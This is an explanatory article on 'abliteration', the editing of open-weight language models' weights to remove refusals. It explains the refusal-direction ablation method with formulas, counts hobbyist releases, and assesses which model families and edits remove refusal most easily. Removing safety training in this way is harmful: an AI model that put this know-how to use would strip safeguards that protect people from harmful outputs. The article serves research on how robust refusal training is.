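# What abliterated open-weight models show about how general refusal mechanisms are

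## What is an abliterated model?

An abliterated model is a language model that someone has edited so that it stops refusing requests. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as one for help with a burglary, and the edited copy answers them. Hobbyists have published such copies since 2024. To make one, they directly change some of the numbers inside the model, without the further training that changing a model's behaviour usually takes.

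Many kinds of people want these copies. failspy, a hobbyist who publishes edited models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, works with biomedical researchers and chemists who have no use for a model's disclaimers. He also mentions therapists who need to discuss sensitive subjects and security testers who need to know how an attacker would break in. The same edit also serves someone who wants the harmful answer for its own sake. For that reason, attackers, defenders and auditors all have a stake in whether safety training survives the edit, as Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*

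Abliteration also provides evidence about whether separately trained chat models refuse harmful requests by the same internal mechanism. Nearly all of these models, which come from several companies and institutes, refuse in much the same words, but the mechanisms behind their refusals may be quite different. If one kind of edit removes refusal in all of them, that is some evidence for a shared mechanism, while a model on which the edit fails is a reason for doubt.

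### Open weights and refusal training

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The procedure gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. Model names often include the number of weights, so "72B" means 72 billion.

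An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known open-weight families. Some developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers, so they can watch for misuse and fix a fault for every user at once. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and anyone who has one can change any of its weights.

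Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of answering or refusing questions. In the second, developers train it on ratings of competing answers and on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. The resulting chat model follows ordinary instructions and refuses many harmful ones. Training produces this behavior by adjusting the model's weights, not by adding explicit rules, so researchers have to find out afterwards how the weights produce refusals.

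### The refusal direction

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations are numbers that it computes afresh for each input. The activations that matter here are in the residual stream, which consists of a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Each of the model's dozens of layers reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Information that an early layer extracts from a request, such as that it concerns a weapon, reaches the later layers through this stream.

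A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. Their recipe is a difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and average its activations, which gives μ(harmful). Do the same with harmless requests, which gives μ(harmless). The refusal direction is then

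r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

Averaging reduces the effect of anything specific to a single request and keeps what separates the two groups. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points in the same direction and has length 1.

Directional ablation removes from an activation h whatever part of it lies along r̂:

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂.

The dot product r̂·h (the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products) measures how far h extends in the refusal direction. The formula subtracts that much of the refusal direction from h.

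Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful requests average (5, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For an activation at the harmful average, r̂·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and so

h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

For an activation at the harmless average, r̂·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and

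h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The two averages are now the same point. This would happen with any numbers, because the averages differed only along r. If the later layers relied on that difference to determine whether the model refuses, it is no longer available to them. Differences at right angles to r̂ are unchanged, and in a real model those make up all but one of several thousand dimensions.

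Ablation also moved the harmless activation, because it too had a component along r̂. If the model was using that component for something other than refusal, ablation has damaged that other function.

Abliteration makes the change permanent by building it into the weights.

### The experiment of 2024

Arditi and colleagues published a preview of the result on 27 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They released the full paper on 17 June, and the peer-reviewed version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They tested 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and computed a separate direction for each model.

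In the first test, each of the 13 models received the same 100 harmful requests twice, once in its released form and once with its refusal direction ablated during inference. The unaltered models refused most of the requests. Ablation sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, which wrote harmful answers instead.

In the second test, Arditi and colleagues instead added r to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests. In the toy example, this turns (2, 1) into (5, 5), so along this single direction a harmless request looks like a harmful one. The models began to refuse requests they had answered before, including, for one model, a request to list three ways in which yoga benefits physical health.

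Showing that the direction causes refusal requires both results. The difference of means alone shows only a correlation. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and vocabulary, so a direction that separates them might represent those differences without affecting whether the model refuses.

Ablation goes further, since it shows that refusal depends on the direction. But it doesn't show that the direction is the refusal mechanism, because many kinds of damage would also stop a model from refusing, including damage that left it unable to produce coherent text. Adding the direction is stronger evidence on this point, because it makes the model fluently refuse a question about yoga, which general damage is unlikely to do.

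The addition test also has a weakness, because the added vector might trigger refusal through a route that the model never uses for real harmful requests. Ablation largely addresses this, since ordinary refusals fail when the direction is removed. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal in these models and on these requests.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and leave open what it represents. They say it might represent a concept such as harm or danger, which then leads to refusal later in the model's computation. They also caution that their finding may not apply to models they did not test. Researchers have since disputed whether a single direction fully explains refusal, and Young describes the later evidence as mixed.

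### The word, and the "uncensored" models before it

The term "abliterated" comes from failspy, a hobbyist who applied the method to a Llama model in 2024. He explained on the model's page that the word was a play on "ablate" and "obliterated". He had made it up only to label his own releases and set them apart from the "uncensored" models already in circulation. He later wrote that he didn't use "ablation" because AI researchers use that word more generally. In an ablation study, they remove any component of a system to see what it contributed. Other hobbyists were calling the technique "orthogonalization".

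On 4 June 2024, mlabonne introduced the technique to a wider audience in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. When a reader objected to the word "abliteration", he attributed it to failspy, but the word stuck. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes deleting a refusal direction as the standard recipe behind popular "uncensored" open-weight models.

Researchers now use "abliteration" in a narrow and a broad sense. Truong, in *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, reserves it for edits that remove an extracted refusal direction from the weights. Young uses it for any weight edit that removes refusal without fine-tuning. The broad sense is more useful for comparing models, and it covers two classes of edit. Direction-based edits estimate one or a few refusal directions and remove them. Optimisation-based edits use a program to search for a change to the weights that meets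 a stated objective, without estimating a direction. The objective is roughly that the model should handle harmful requests as it handles harmless ones and otherwise stay the same.

The "uncensored" models that failspy wanted to distance himself from were made by further training, or fine-tuning. In one version, which a reader described in mlabonne's thread, people took a model that had been through only the first stage of training and taught it to follow instructions using examples with the refusals left out, so it never learned to refuse. In another, people trained a finished chat model further on harmful requests with compliant answers. Arditi and colleagues contrast their own method, which needs no examples of harmful answers, with this second approach.

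Fine-tuning and direction-based editing can produce models that behave alike, but a successful direction-based edit reveals more about how the original model refused. Fine-tuning can change a great many weights at once, in whatever way fits the examples, so its success gives little clue to the original refusal mechanism. A direction-based edit relies on a specific guess about the model's internals. Success supports that guess, while failure means that something about the guess or its execution was wrong. An optimisation-based edit falls between the two, because its success shows that some limited change to the weights is enough to remove refusal, but not that refusal took any particular form in the model.

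Neither class of edit adds knowledge. The hobbyist failspy reported that Phi-3, a Microsoft model trained on carefully selected text, stopped refusing after the edit but still could not produce the requested material, whereas Llama could. He said he had not tested his observations thoroughly. Even so, a developer can keep a model from giving an answer either by leaving the subject out of its training data or by training it to refuse, and abliteration undoes only the refusal training.

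### How researchers measure what is left

"Abliterated" describes the edit made to a model and doesn't guarantee its result. failspy warned on his model page that the edited model might still refuse a request or lecture the user about ethics. Researchers measure how well an edit worked by giving the model the same harmful test requests before and after it. Baseline refusal is the share of these requests that the model refuses before the edit, and residual refusal is the share it still refuses afterward. The test requests should differ from those used to guide the edit, since an edit can work on those requests and fail on others.

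Researchers then need a way to decide which responses are refusals. The simpler method is a keyword count, in which a program searches each response for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI" and counts a refusal if it finds one. Among other faults, this method misses refusals that are worded unusually. The alternative is a judge, a separate model that reads each response and labels it as refusal or compliance. Arditi and colleagues used both a keyword count and a second model, but the second model labeled whether the response contained harmful content, not whether it was a refusal. Young relies mainly on a judge named WildGuard and notes that nobody has checked its labels against human labels for edited models specifically.

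A response can also be neither a refusal nor an answer. Editing sometimes makes a model produce empty or endlessly repetitive text, which a keyword count scores as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Young flags these responses separately, and also marks those cut off by the length limit.

The last common measure concerns everything that the edit was supposed to leave alone. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. If the original gives token i the probability pᵢ and the edited model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

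KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

with the sum running over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that only two first words are possible, and that the original gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An edited model with 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.04, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.37.

Researchers usually compute the figure on harmless requests, where the edit should change nothing. Arditi and colleagues used it to discard candidate directions whose removal disturbed ordinary behaviour. The figure often covers only the first token of the response, which is quick to compute but leaves out the rest. Young therefore adds a second measure that covers whole responses.

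Residual refusal is the most readily quoted of these numbers, but it means little without the baseline. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses 90 of them before the edit and 20 after it, while Model B refuses 25 before and 20 after. Both have a residual refusal of 20%, so they would look equally easy to edit in a table that listed only this number, even though the edit reduced A's refusals by 70 and B's by only 5.

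Young addresses this by measuring the share of requests refused by the original model that the edited model still refuses. If the 20 remaining refusals all come from requests that the original also refused, the share is 22% for model A (20 of 90) and 80% for model B (20 of 25). Model B's figure is less certain because it is based on only 25 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91%. A model that refused few requests before editing is a poor test of whether an edit works, because it has little refusal to remove.

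## In what sense are the released models a natural experiment?

In a natural experiment, something outside a researcher's control exposes some cases to a treatment and spares others, and the researcher learns by comparing them. The textbook case comes from the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies piped water to the same districts, often to houses in the same street, but one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow found far more deaths among the other company's customers. He had not assigned anyone to either company, but neighbouring households differed little apart from their water, so the comparison came close to a deliberate experiment.

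Abliterated models resemble a natural experiment. Hobbyists have applied related edits to models from many developers, for their own reasons, and put the results online. The units are the released models, and the treatment is the edit. The outcomes are residual refusal, compared with baseline refusal, and side effects, meaning any change in behaviour unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* isolates side effects with a betting task on which the original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing. There was no refusal to remove, so any difference between the original and edited models had to be a side effect.

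In one respect, the models are better suited to a natural experiment than Snow's households. Each household got its water from one of two companies, but anyone can run both a model and its edited copy on the same requests. This comparison shows what the edit did to that model without random assignment, because the model serves as its own control. Difficulties arise when researchers compare different models, which they must do to learn whether refusal works the same way in all of them.

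### What the experiment lacks

Hobbyists edit the models they want to use, whereas a designed study would start from a list of base models (the unedited originals), assign edits at random or give every model the same one, and record every result. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed modified models on Hugging Face and found them clustered around 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a good home graphics card. Sokhansanj thinks hobbyists concentrate on the most capable models with the largest communities. Popular models also attract more attempts, and so more chances of a successful edit, which means that a family with many working releases may be easy to edit or may only be popular.

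The treatment also varies, and the label "abliterated" is little guide to what a release's maker did. Abliterlitics, a hobbyist's project for auditing edited models, compared 23 releases of one small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, and found six families of method. One edit changed 21 of the model's tensors (the blocks in which a model stores its weights) and another changed 381. At least one release was an edited model that someone had then fine-tuned. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* examined twelve releases of a larger relative and counted ten full weight edits and two adapters, which are small add-on files of weight changes.

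A worse problem is that hobbyists can adjust the edit to the model. If a model still refuses after the first edit, they can try a stronger or different one and publish only when the refusals have gone. Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, which can make the drug look useless. With abliterated models, it can make refusals that were hard to remove look easy to remove. Both kinds of model may be published with the same low residual refusal, differing only in how much work the editing took, which a published file doesn't record.

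No one keeps a full record of failures, either. A hobbyist who fails to edit a model has little reason to upload it, and a model with no edited release may have resisted editing or may have interested nobody. Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5% of the modified releases before 1 March 2025 and 1.4% afterwards. Sokhansanj takes the fall as a sign that hobbyists had found Phi's safeguards hard to remove, but a loss of interest would have produced the same fall. Failspy's experience more naturally suggests a loss of interest, since his edited Phi-3 still lacked the answers.

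### How many there are, and who makes them

Estimates of the population differ by a factor of more than two, mostly because people have counted different things. Sokhansanj had collected 8,608 repositories (Hugging Face pages that each hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts when he stopped on 9 September 2025. He searched names, tags and descriptions for "abliterated" and much broader terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". His collection therefore includes fine-tuned models and merges, which combine the weights of several models, and perhaps some role-playing models that nobody had edited to stop refusing.

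An NPR story of May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, gives a later but smaller count of over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The population had not necessarily shrunk, because NPR's figure covers only abliterated models, though the story doesn't explain how they were counted. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026 under "abliterated" and two related tags. In an undated description, the operators of a community catalogue claim over 15,000 abliterated models from more than 3,600 authors, but the catalogue also includes repackaged and fine-tuned models.

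The figures use different definitions, so the differences between them don't measure growth. NPR's two figures, however, use the same label, and they imply a tenfold rise between 2024 and May 2026. Sokhansanj's monthly data, which cover a wider category, show new releases accelerating most in the second half of 2024 and slowing by the summer of 2025, which he links to a shortage of notable new base models. Automation has since made editing much easier. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* reports that the developer of one automated tool told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it since its release in late 2025. If NPR's count included all of these models, they would make up more than half of its total, but nobody has shown that it did.

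Most of the released models come from a few base families. Sokhansanj attributed 4,386 of the 8,608 repositories he studied, or 51%, to Llama. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% after it, and Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. These shares are approximate because he inferred the families from names, tags and configuration files, but no plausible correction would make the repositories an even sample of the world's chat models.

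Publishing is just as concentrated. Twenty accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and received 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track. One account hosted 1,593 repositories, or 18.5%.

### Why thousands of releases are few observations

Two observations are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Observations of released models are often far from independent. If an edited model has stopped refusing, a compressed copy of it almost certainly has too, so testing the copy adds almost no information.

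Many releases are copies of this kind. At least 4,609 of Sokhansanj's repositories, or 53.5%, contain files in GGUF, a format designed for running models on home computers. Hobbyists commonly convert a model to GGUF after somebody has edited the full-size version, often storing each weight less precisely to save memory. Sokhansanj regards the compressed versions mainly as a final step after editing. He also says several of the busiest accounts belong to individuals who routinely convert and host models, so the account that publishes a release may not belong to the person who edited the model.

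Other releases are built on models that had already been edited. One hobbyist fine-tunes a model that another has abliterated, and a third merges the result with another model. The operators of the community catalogue report chains six generations long.

Survey statisticians have a formula for what this costs. If n observations fall into equal groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then the average of all n is only as precise as the average of

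n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8,600 releases derive from 100 base models, 86 from each, and that ρ is 0.8. Then

n_eff = 8,600 / (1 + 85 × 0.8) = 8,600 / 69 ≈ 125.

If all the releases from one base model gave identical results, ρ would be 1 and n_eff would be 100, the number of base models. Unequal groups usually lower n_eff further, and so do similarities between related base models. For example, DeepSeek made one of its open-weight models by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text generated by DeepSeek's larger R1 model. The 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested came from only four developers.

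Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The gap leaves little doubt that modification usually works. But the sample is less varied than its size suggests, which makes it weaker evidence of how widely modification works. Ten of the 20 modified models have "Qwen" in their names, and seven came from one account. The most compliant model was made by merging other models, one of which was also among the 20.

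Fifteen of the 20 modified models have names that mark them as abliterated, and some of those are also fine-tuned. Not every modified model is paired with its original. Sokhansanj tested an edited GLM model, for instance, but no original GLM. One of his five unmodified models already complied with 39% of the requests, so it had less refusal to remove. The difference of about 61 percentage points therefore combines the effect of modification with differences between the models, and it isn't an estimate of what abliteration does to a typical model.

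Published studies can overlap too. Young's companion paper on the Qwen2.5 family shares 19 models with his study of release pairs, and both papers use the same stored responses for those models, so agreement between them about these 19 is not independent evidence.

Different edits of one base model still show how much of a result depends on the edit, because the model stays the same. To learn whether refusal works alike in different models, researchers need one kind of edit applied in the same way to base models from unrelated developers. For this question, the number of such base models matters far more than the number of releases.

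### What "universal" could mean

If someone edited every base model in the same way and refusal vanished from all of them, people might conclude that refusal is universal, but they could mean at least three different things by that.

Universality of method is the claim that the same kind of edit removes refusal in every model. If the claim is true, any model that refused often enough beforehand to make a fair test should rarely refuse after a competent edit of that kind. A model that kept refusing after repeated, careful edits would be evidence against the claim. That evidence would be clearest if a different kind of edit then worked, because it would show that the model's refusal could be removed, but not by the first method.

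How much we learn from the claim that the same kind of edit works on every model depends on what counts as the same kind. Direction-based editing is specific enough that one model on which it failed could refute the claim. If any weight change that eventually works counts, hardly any result could refute the claim, and it would reveal little about how models refuse. Optimisation-based edits already have this problem in part, since they can succeed on models that have little in common internally.

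Universality of form is the claim that refusal has the same geometry in every model, such as one dominant direction. If every model has one dominant refusal direction, deleting a good estimate of it should remove nearly all refusal in each model, and deleting further directions should add little. A model that kept refusing after losing its best single direction, and stopped only after losing several at once, would be evidence against the claim.

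Even that result would only be suggestive. Young points out that the edits now in use differ in the size of the change they make, what they optimise and where they search, as well as in the picture of refusal they are based on. Comparing these families of edits cannot by itself show which theory of geometry is right, because one edit may do better simply by making a larger change.

Deleting a single direction may stop refusal even in a model that represents refusal along many directions, provided the others depend on the deleted one. Successful abliteration with one direction therefore also leaves open how the model represents refusal. Studies that examine the geometry of the activations directly are a better test.

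The most ambitious claim is universality of mechanism, that the same internal computation produces refusal in every model. Two models might both detect harm in an early layer and trigger refusal in a later one. The edit could remove the detection in model A, but leave it intact in model B and block only the refusal step. Both models would then answer harmful requests, and counting refusals would not distinguish them. This is a serious possibility, since Young cites findings that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

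If models share a refusal mechanism, edits at corresponding points should remove refusal by disabling the same step in each model, and one would expect broadly similar side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* reports that the same operation made Gemma express less confidence in its decisions and made Qwen express more. This counts only slightly against a shared mechanism, because Gemma and Qwen could refuse in exactly the same way and still differ in what else they use the deleted direction for. Lists of successful and failed edits can't refute a shared mechanism. That would take a study that traced the computation in two models step by step and found that they reached refusal by different routes.

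The claims therefore differ greatly in strength. If every model refused by the same computation and stored it in the same way, one method would very probably work on all of them. But one method could also work on models that differ in these respects, as models A and B show. Easy edits across many unrelated families would be good evidence for universality of method, weaker evidence for universality of form, and even weaker evidence for universality of mechanism.

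### Why successes and failures count differently

An edit that removes refusal and leaves the model coherent shows that some removable component matters to refusal, as the 2024 ablation test did. This holds even if the editor's skill is in doubt, but it doesn't tell us what the component does.

A failed edit has more possible causes. Young lists several in the model itself. Newer safety training may spread refusal over more dimensions, and later layers may partly compensate for what the edit removed. Some architectures let part of a deleted direction back into the residual stream, which would weaken the edit even if refusal had the same form as in older models. But the edit itself may also be at fault, for example if the requests used to estimate the direction were badly chosen. In that case, the model might be no different from those on which the edit worked right away.

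The 23 releases of Gemma 4 E4B show how misleading a single failure can be. Abliterlitics had a judge review each release's responses to a standard set of harmful requests and reports how often the release gave the harmful answer. The release whose edit changed 381 tensors did so 72.0% of the time, compared with 93.8% for one whose edit changed 21 tensors and 100% for another release. Someone who had seen only the 72.0% might have concluded that the model was partly resistant. All the releases began from the same original, so the shortfall must come from the edit. Some of the shortfall may not be refusal, because the 381-tensor edit also produced 24 empty responses and 39 that broke off early. These are one hobbyist's unreviewed figures, but the comparison relies only on the large differences between them.

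Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-executed edit removes refusal 95% of the time from models that share a common mechanism and 80% of the time from a model with its own mechanism. One failure would then be much stronger evidence than one success, because a failure favours a separate mechanism by a factor of 4 (0.20 / 0.05), while a success favours the shared mechanism by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.80).

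Now suppose that editors botch three edits in ten, and that a botched edit fails on any model. The weight of a success stays the same, because both of its probabilities shrink by the same proportion:

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.80) ≈ 1.2.

The weight of a failure collapses:

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.20) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.44 / 0.335 ≈ 1.3.

Several successes can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Ten successes from unrelated base models would give a combined factor of about 5.6, while ten compressed copies of one edited model would still give only 1.2.

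A failed edit is stronger evidence about the model when the edit is unlikely to have been botched. Ideally, the same edit has worked on comparable models, and several people have tried it on the one that resisted. Young's release pairs partly address this concern, because he edited the older and newer models with the same prompts and the same nominal search budget. But he notes that his figures measure the refusal that remains after a fixed amount of searching, and an attacker who searched for longer might remove more.

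## In which model families was refusal removed easily?

Calling a model easy to edit can mean that little refusal remained, that the edit changed little else, or that the edit took little effort. A model can be easy to edit in one of these senses but not another. For example, an edit that reduces a model to gibberish removes its refusals but also makes it useless.

Residual refusal measures how completely refusal was removed, and KL divergence roughly measures how much else changed. Effort has no standard measure. Researchers usually report computing time, which leaves out the hours a person spent. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) gives figures for all three, but only for eight models.

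### Eight models, one tool

Young tried four public tools on sixteen chat models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. All four tools make direction-based edits. One tool automatically tries many versions of the edit and scores each on KL divergence and remaining refusals.

The searching tool ran on all sixteen models, and the other three ran on eleven, nine and five. These counts are weak evidence about refusal, because Young counted a tool as successful if it processed the model. Most of the gaps arose because the software didn't support a model's architecture or Young hadn't tested the combination.

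The refusal figures come only from the searching tool and cover eight of the sixteen models. Young calls these eight representative, but they exclude both Gemma models and the only Phi model. Sokhansanj suspected that Phi resisted editing, and a larger Gemma model did resist it in Young's later work, so the reported figures may make the method look better than it is.

Young gave each edited model 100 harmful requests and used a keyword count to identify refusals. Young also measured KL divergence on the first token of the responses to 100 harmless requests. The intervals below account for the uncertainty from the small number of harmful requests, but not for errors in the keyword count.

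| Model | Refusals left per 100 | 95% interval | KL divergence | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 | 1–7 | 0.076 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 10–24 | 0.043 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 10–24 | 0.317 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 17–33 | 0.056 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 18–34 | 0.210 | 56 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 18–34 | 0.248 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 33–52 | 1.646 | 41 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 54 | 44–63 | 1.605 | 109 |

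Only Zephyr almost entirely stopped refusing. The next five models can't be ranked reliably because their intervals overlap heavily and Young edited each model only once.

For disturbance to the model, Young treats a divergence below 0.1 as excellent and one above 1.0 as a significant shift. Zephyr, DeepSeek and Llama fall below 0.1. The figures for Qwen2.5 and StableLM are very large. For comparison, a change from 90–10 odds to 50–50 between two possible first words gives a divergence of only 0.37.

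The time column is less informative. Every model got the same search budget, so the minutes mainly reflect how fast each model runs, not how much searching it would take to reach a given result. Still, the edit takes little compute, at no more than two hours on one data-centre graphics processor. One of the tools that doesn't search needed about two minutes per model, but Young gives no refusal counts for its edits, so his figures don't show whether two minutes was enough.

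### A correlation that rests on two models

Across the eight models, refusals left and KL divergence have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Young describes this as consistent with a trade-off between removing refusal and preserving the model's other behaviour. A trade-off would normally produce the opposite pattern. An editor can vary the strength of a direction-based edit by subtracting only a fraction α of the component along the refusal direction:

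h′ = h − α(r̂·h)r̂.

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. Within one model, a larger α should generally leave fewer refusals and cause more disturbance, so high divergence should go with few refusals. Young instead found high divergence together with many refusals, which means some edits were worse on both measures.

One possible reason is that refusal in those models overlaps with other functions, so an edit does a lot of damage before it removes much refusal. Another is that the search may have found poor edits for two models. Eight data points are too few to tell which explanation is right, and most of the correlation comes from Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.31. With only six models left, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.7 to 0.9, so even its sign is uncertain.

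Young edited Qwen2.5-7B again in his later study of release pairs, using a newer version of the same tool, a search twice as long and a limit of 0.1 on first-token divergence. The unedited model refused 72.1% of the harmful requests. Three direction-based edits reduced that to between 12.2% and 20.6%, while a fourth left it at 52.6%. The two studies used different harmful requests and counted refusals differently, but they measured divergence in the same way, and it fell from 1.646 to 0.1 or less. The poor 2025 result is therefore better evidence about that particular edit than about Qwen2.5-7B. StableLM-2-12B has not been retested in this way.

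### Counting disclaimers as refusals

The keyword count may have made some models look harder to edit than they were. In 2025, Young checked it against a small classifier on 900 responses from six of the edited models. The classifier was trained to tell refusals from disclaimers (warnings attached to attempted answers). The keyword count classed 72.2% of the responses as non-refusals, and the classifier classed 95.7%. Most of the disagreements involved answers with disclaimers, which contain the stock phrases used to detect refusals.

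The keyword count flagged half of Qwen2.5-7B's responses as refusals, and the classifier flagged none. Switching to the classifier moved Qwen2.5-7B from last to first among the six models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from first to fifth, and DeepSeek-7B came last, with 84.7% of its responses classed as non-refusals.

The classifier may also be wrong, since Young had no human labels to compare it with. But human labels from another study also suggest that keyword counts overstate refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic methods with human judgements of 4,400 responses. Its keyword count recognised only 66% of the responses in which a model had complied, and counted the rest as refusals. Those responses came mostly from unedited models, and edited ones may well attach disclaimers more often. The figures for residual refusals in the table are therefore probably too high,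 and the order of the models is unreliable.

### The missing baseline

A more serious gap is that Young's 2025 comparison gives no baseline refusal for any model.

This matters most for Zephyr, which appears to be the easiest model to remove refusal from. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning the first Mistral 7B model on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. GPT-4 rated the answers on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. Tunstall and colleagues say they did not consider safety, including whether the model would produce harmful outputs or illegal advice. Young quotes a warning from Zephyr's makers that it is "likely to generate problematic text when prompted".

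Xie and colleagues tested Zephyr without any edit, and it complied with 87.5% of their 440 unsafe requests. It complied with every request about harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, the three categories that the 56 models in their study refused most often, with average compliance of 9–11%.

Zephyr complied less often with two other sets of unsafe requests, 65.8% of the time on HarmBench and 22.1% on ALERT. Its baseline refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from about an eighth to more than three quarters, depending on the requests. Young gives no baseline for his own 100 requests, so the edit that left two refusals may have removed anywhere from about 10 refusals to more than 70.

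Young had predicted that Zephyr would be easy to edit because its developers used DPO alone. He considers the result consistent with that prediction but wants more such models tested before drawing a stronger conclusion. "DPO alone" is a loose description, because the developers first fine-tuned Zephyr on example conversations. A simpler explanation for the low figure is that nobody had tried to teach Zephyr to refuse.

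DeepSeek-7B has a similar problem. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports baseline refusal rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, of 57.3% for DeepSeek-7B, 96.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 98.3% for Qwen3-8B. Dividing Young's residual figures by these baselines suggests that DeepSeek kept about 28% of its refusals (16 of 57) and Qwen3-8B about 25% (25 of 98). This calculation is crude because the two sources used different requests and counted refusals differently, but it leaves no reason to think that DeepSeek was easier to edit than Qwen3.

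The evidence for Mistral-7B is less direct because Xie and colleagues tested the version just before the one Young edited. That version complied with 67% of their unsafe requests without any editing. Zephyr, DeepSeek and Mistral, the models with signs of weak refusal before editing, had the fewest refusals left afterward.

The evidence that refusal was easy to remove is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B. Its edit took the least time and caused the second-smallest divergence, though the edited model still refused 24 of every 100 requests. Its refusal rate before the edit is also missing, but its close predecessor Llama-3-8B complied with only 22% of the requests in Xie and colleagues' test, which suggests that Llama-3.1-8B originally refused often too.

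### Older releases with a known baseline

Young's study of release pairs is better evidence of how easily refusal was removed, because it reports refusal before and after every edit. The older model in each of the five pairs comes from 2024 or early 2025. Young tested the models on 972 harmful requests not used in the search and labeled the responses with the judge WildGuard. Every model had the same search budget and the same 0.1 limit on divergence, so differences in refusal don't simply reflect more computing or a larger disturbance to the first token.

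| Older model | Released | Baseline refusal | Residual refusal, direction-based edits | Residual refusal, optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sept 2024 | 72.1% | 12.2–52.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sept 2024 | 76.8% | 3.9–47.4% | 6.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | Mar 2025 | 83.2% | 3.6–33.5% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | Sept 2024 | 55.7% | 3.7–32.8% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | June 2024 | 88.3% | 45.2–73.8% | 26.6% |

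For OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI's open-weight family), the two Qwen models and Mistral Small, at least one direction-based edit reduced refusal from well over half of the requests to about an eighth or less. This is good evidence that refusal was easy to remove, in the sense that little of it remained, and the limit on divergence gives some assurance that the rest of the model's behaviour changed little.

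How easily refusal can be removed from a model depends on the edit used. Two of the edits to Qwen2.5-32B each deleted one direction, but one left 47.4% of the requests refused and the other left 3.9%. The results differed because of how each edit treated the rest of the weights and the model's ordinary activations on harmless requests. Someone who had tried only the plainer edit, which left more refusals, might have reported that Qwen2.5-32B resisted abliteration.

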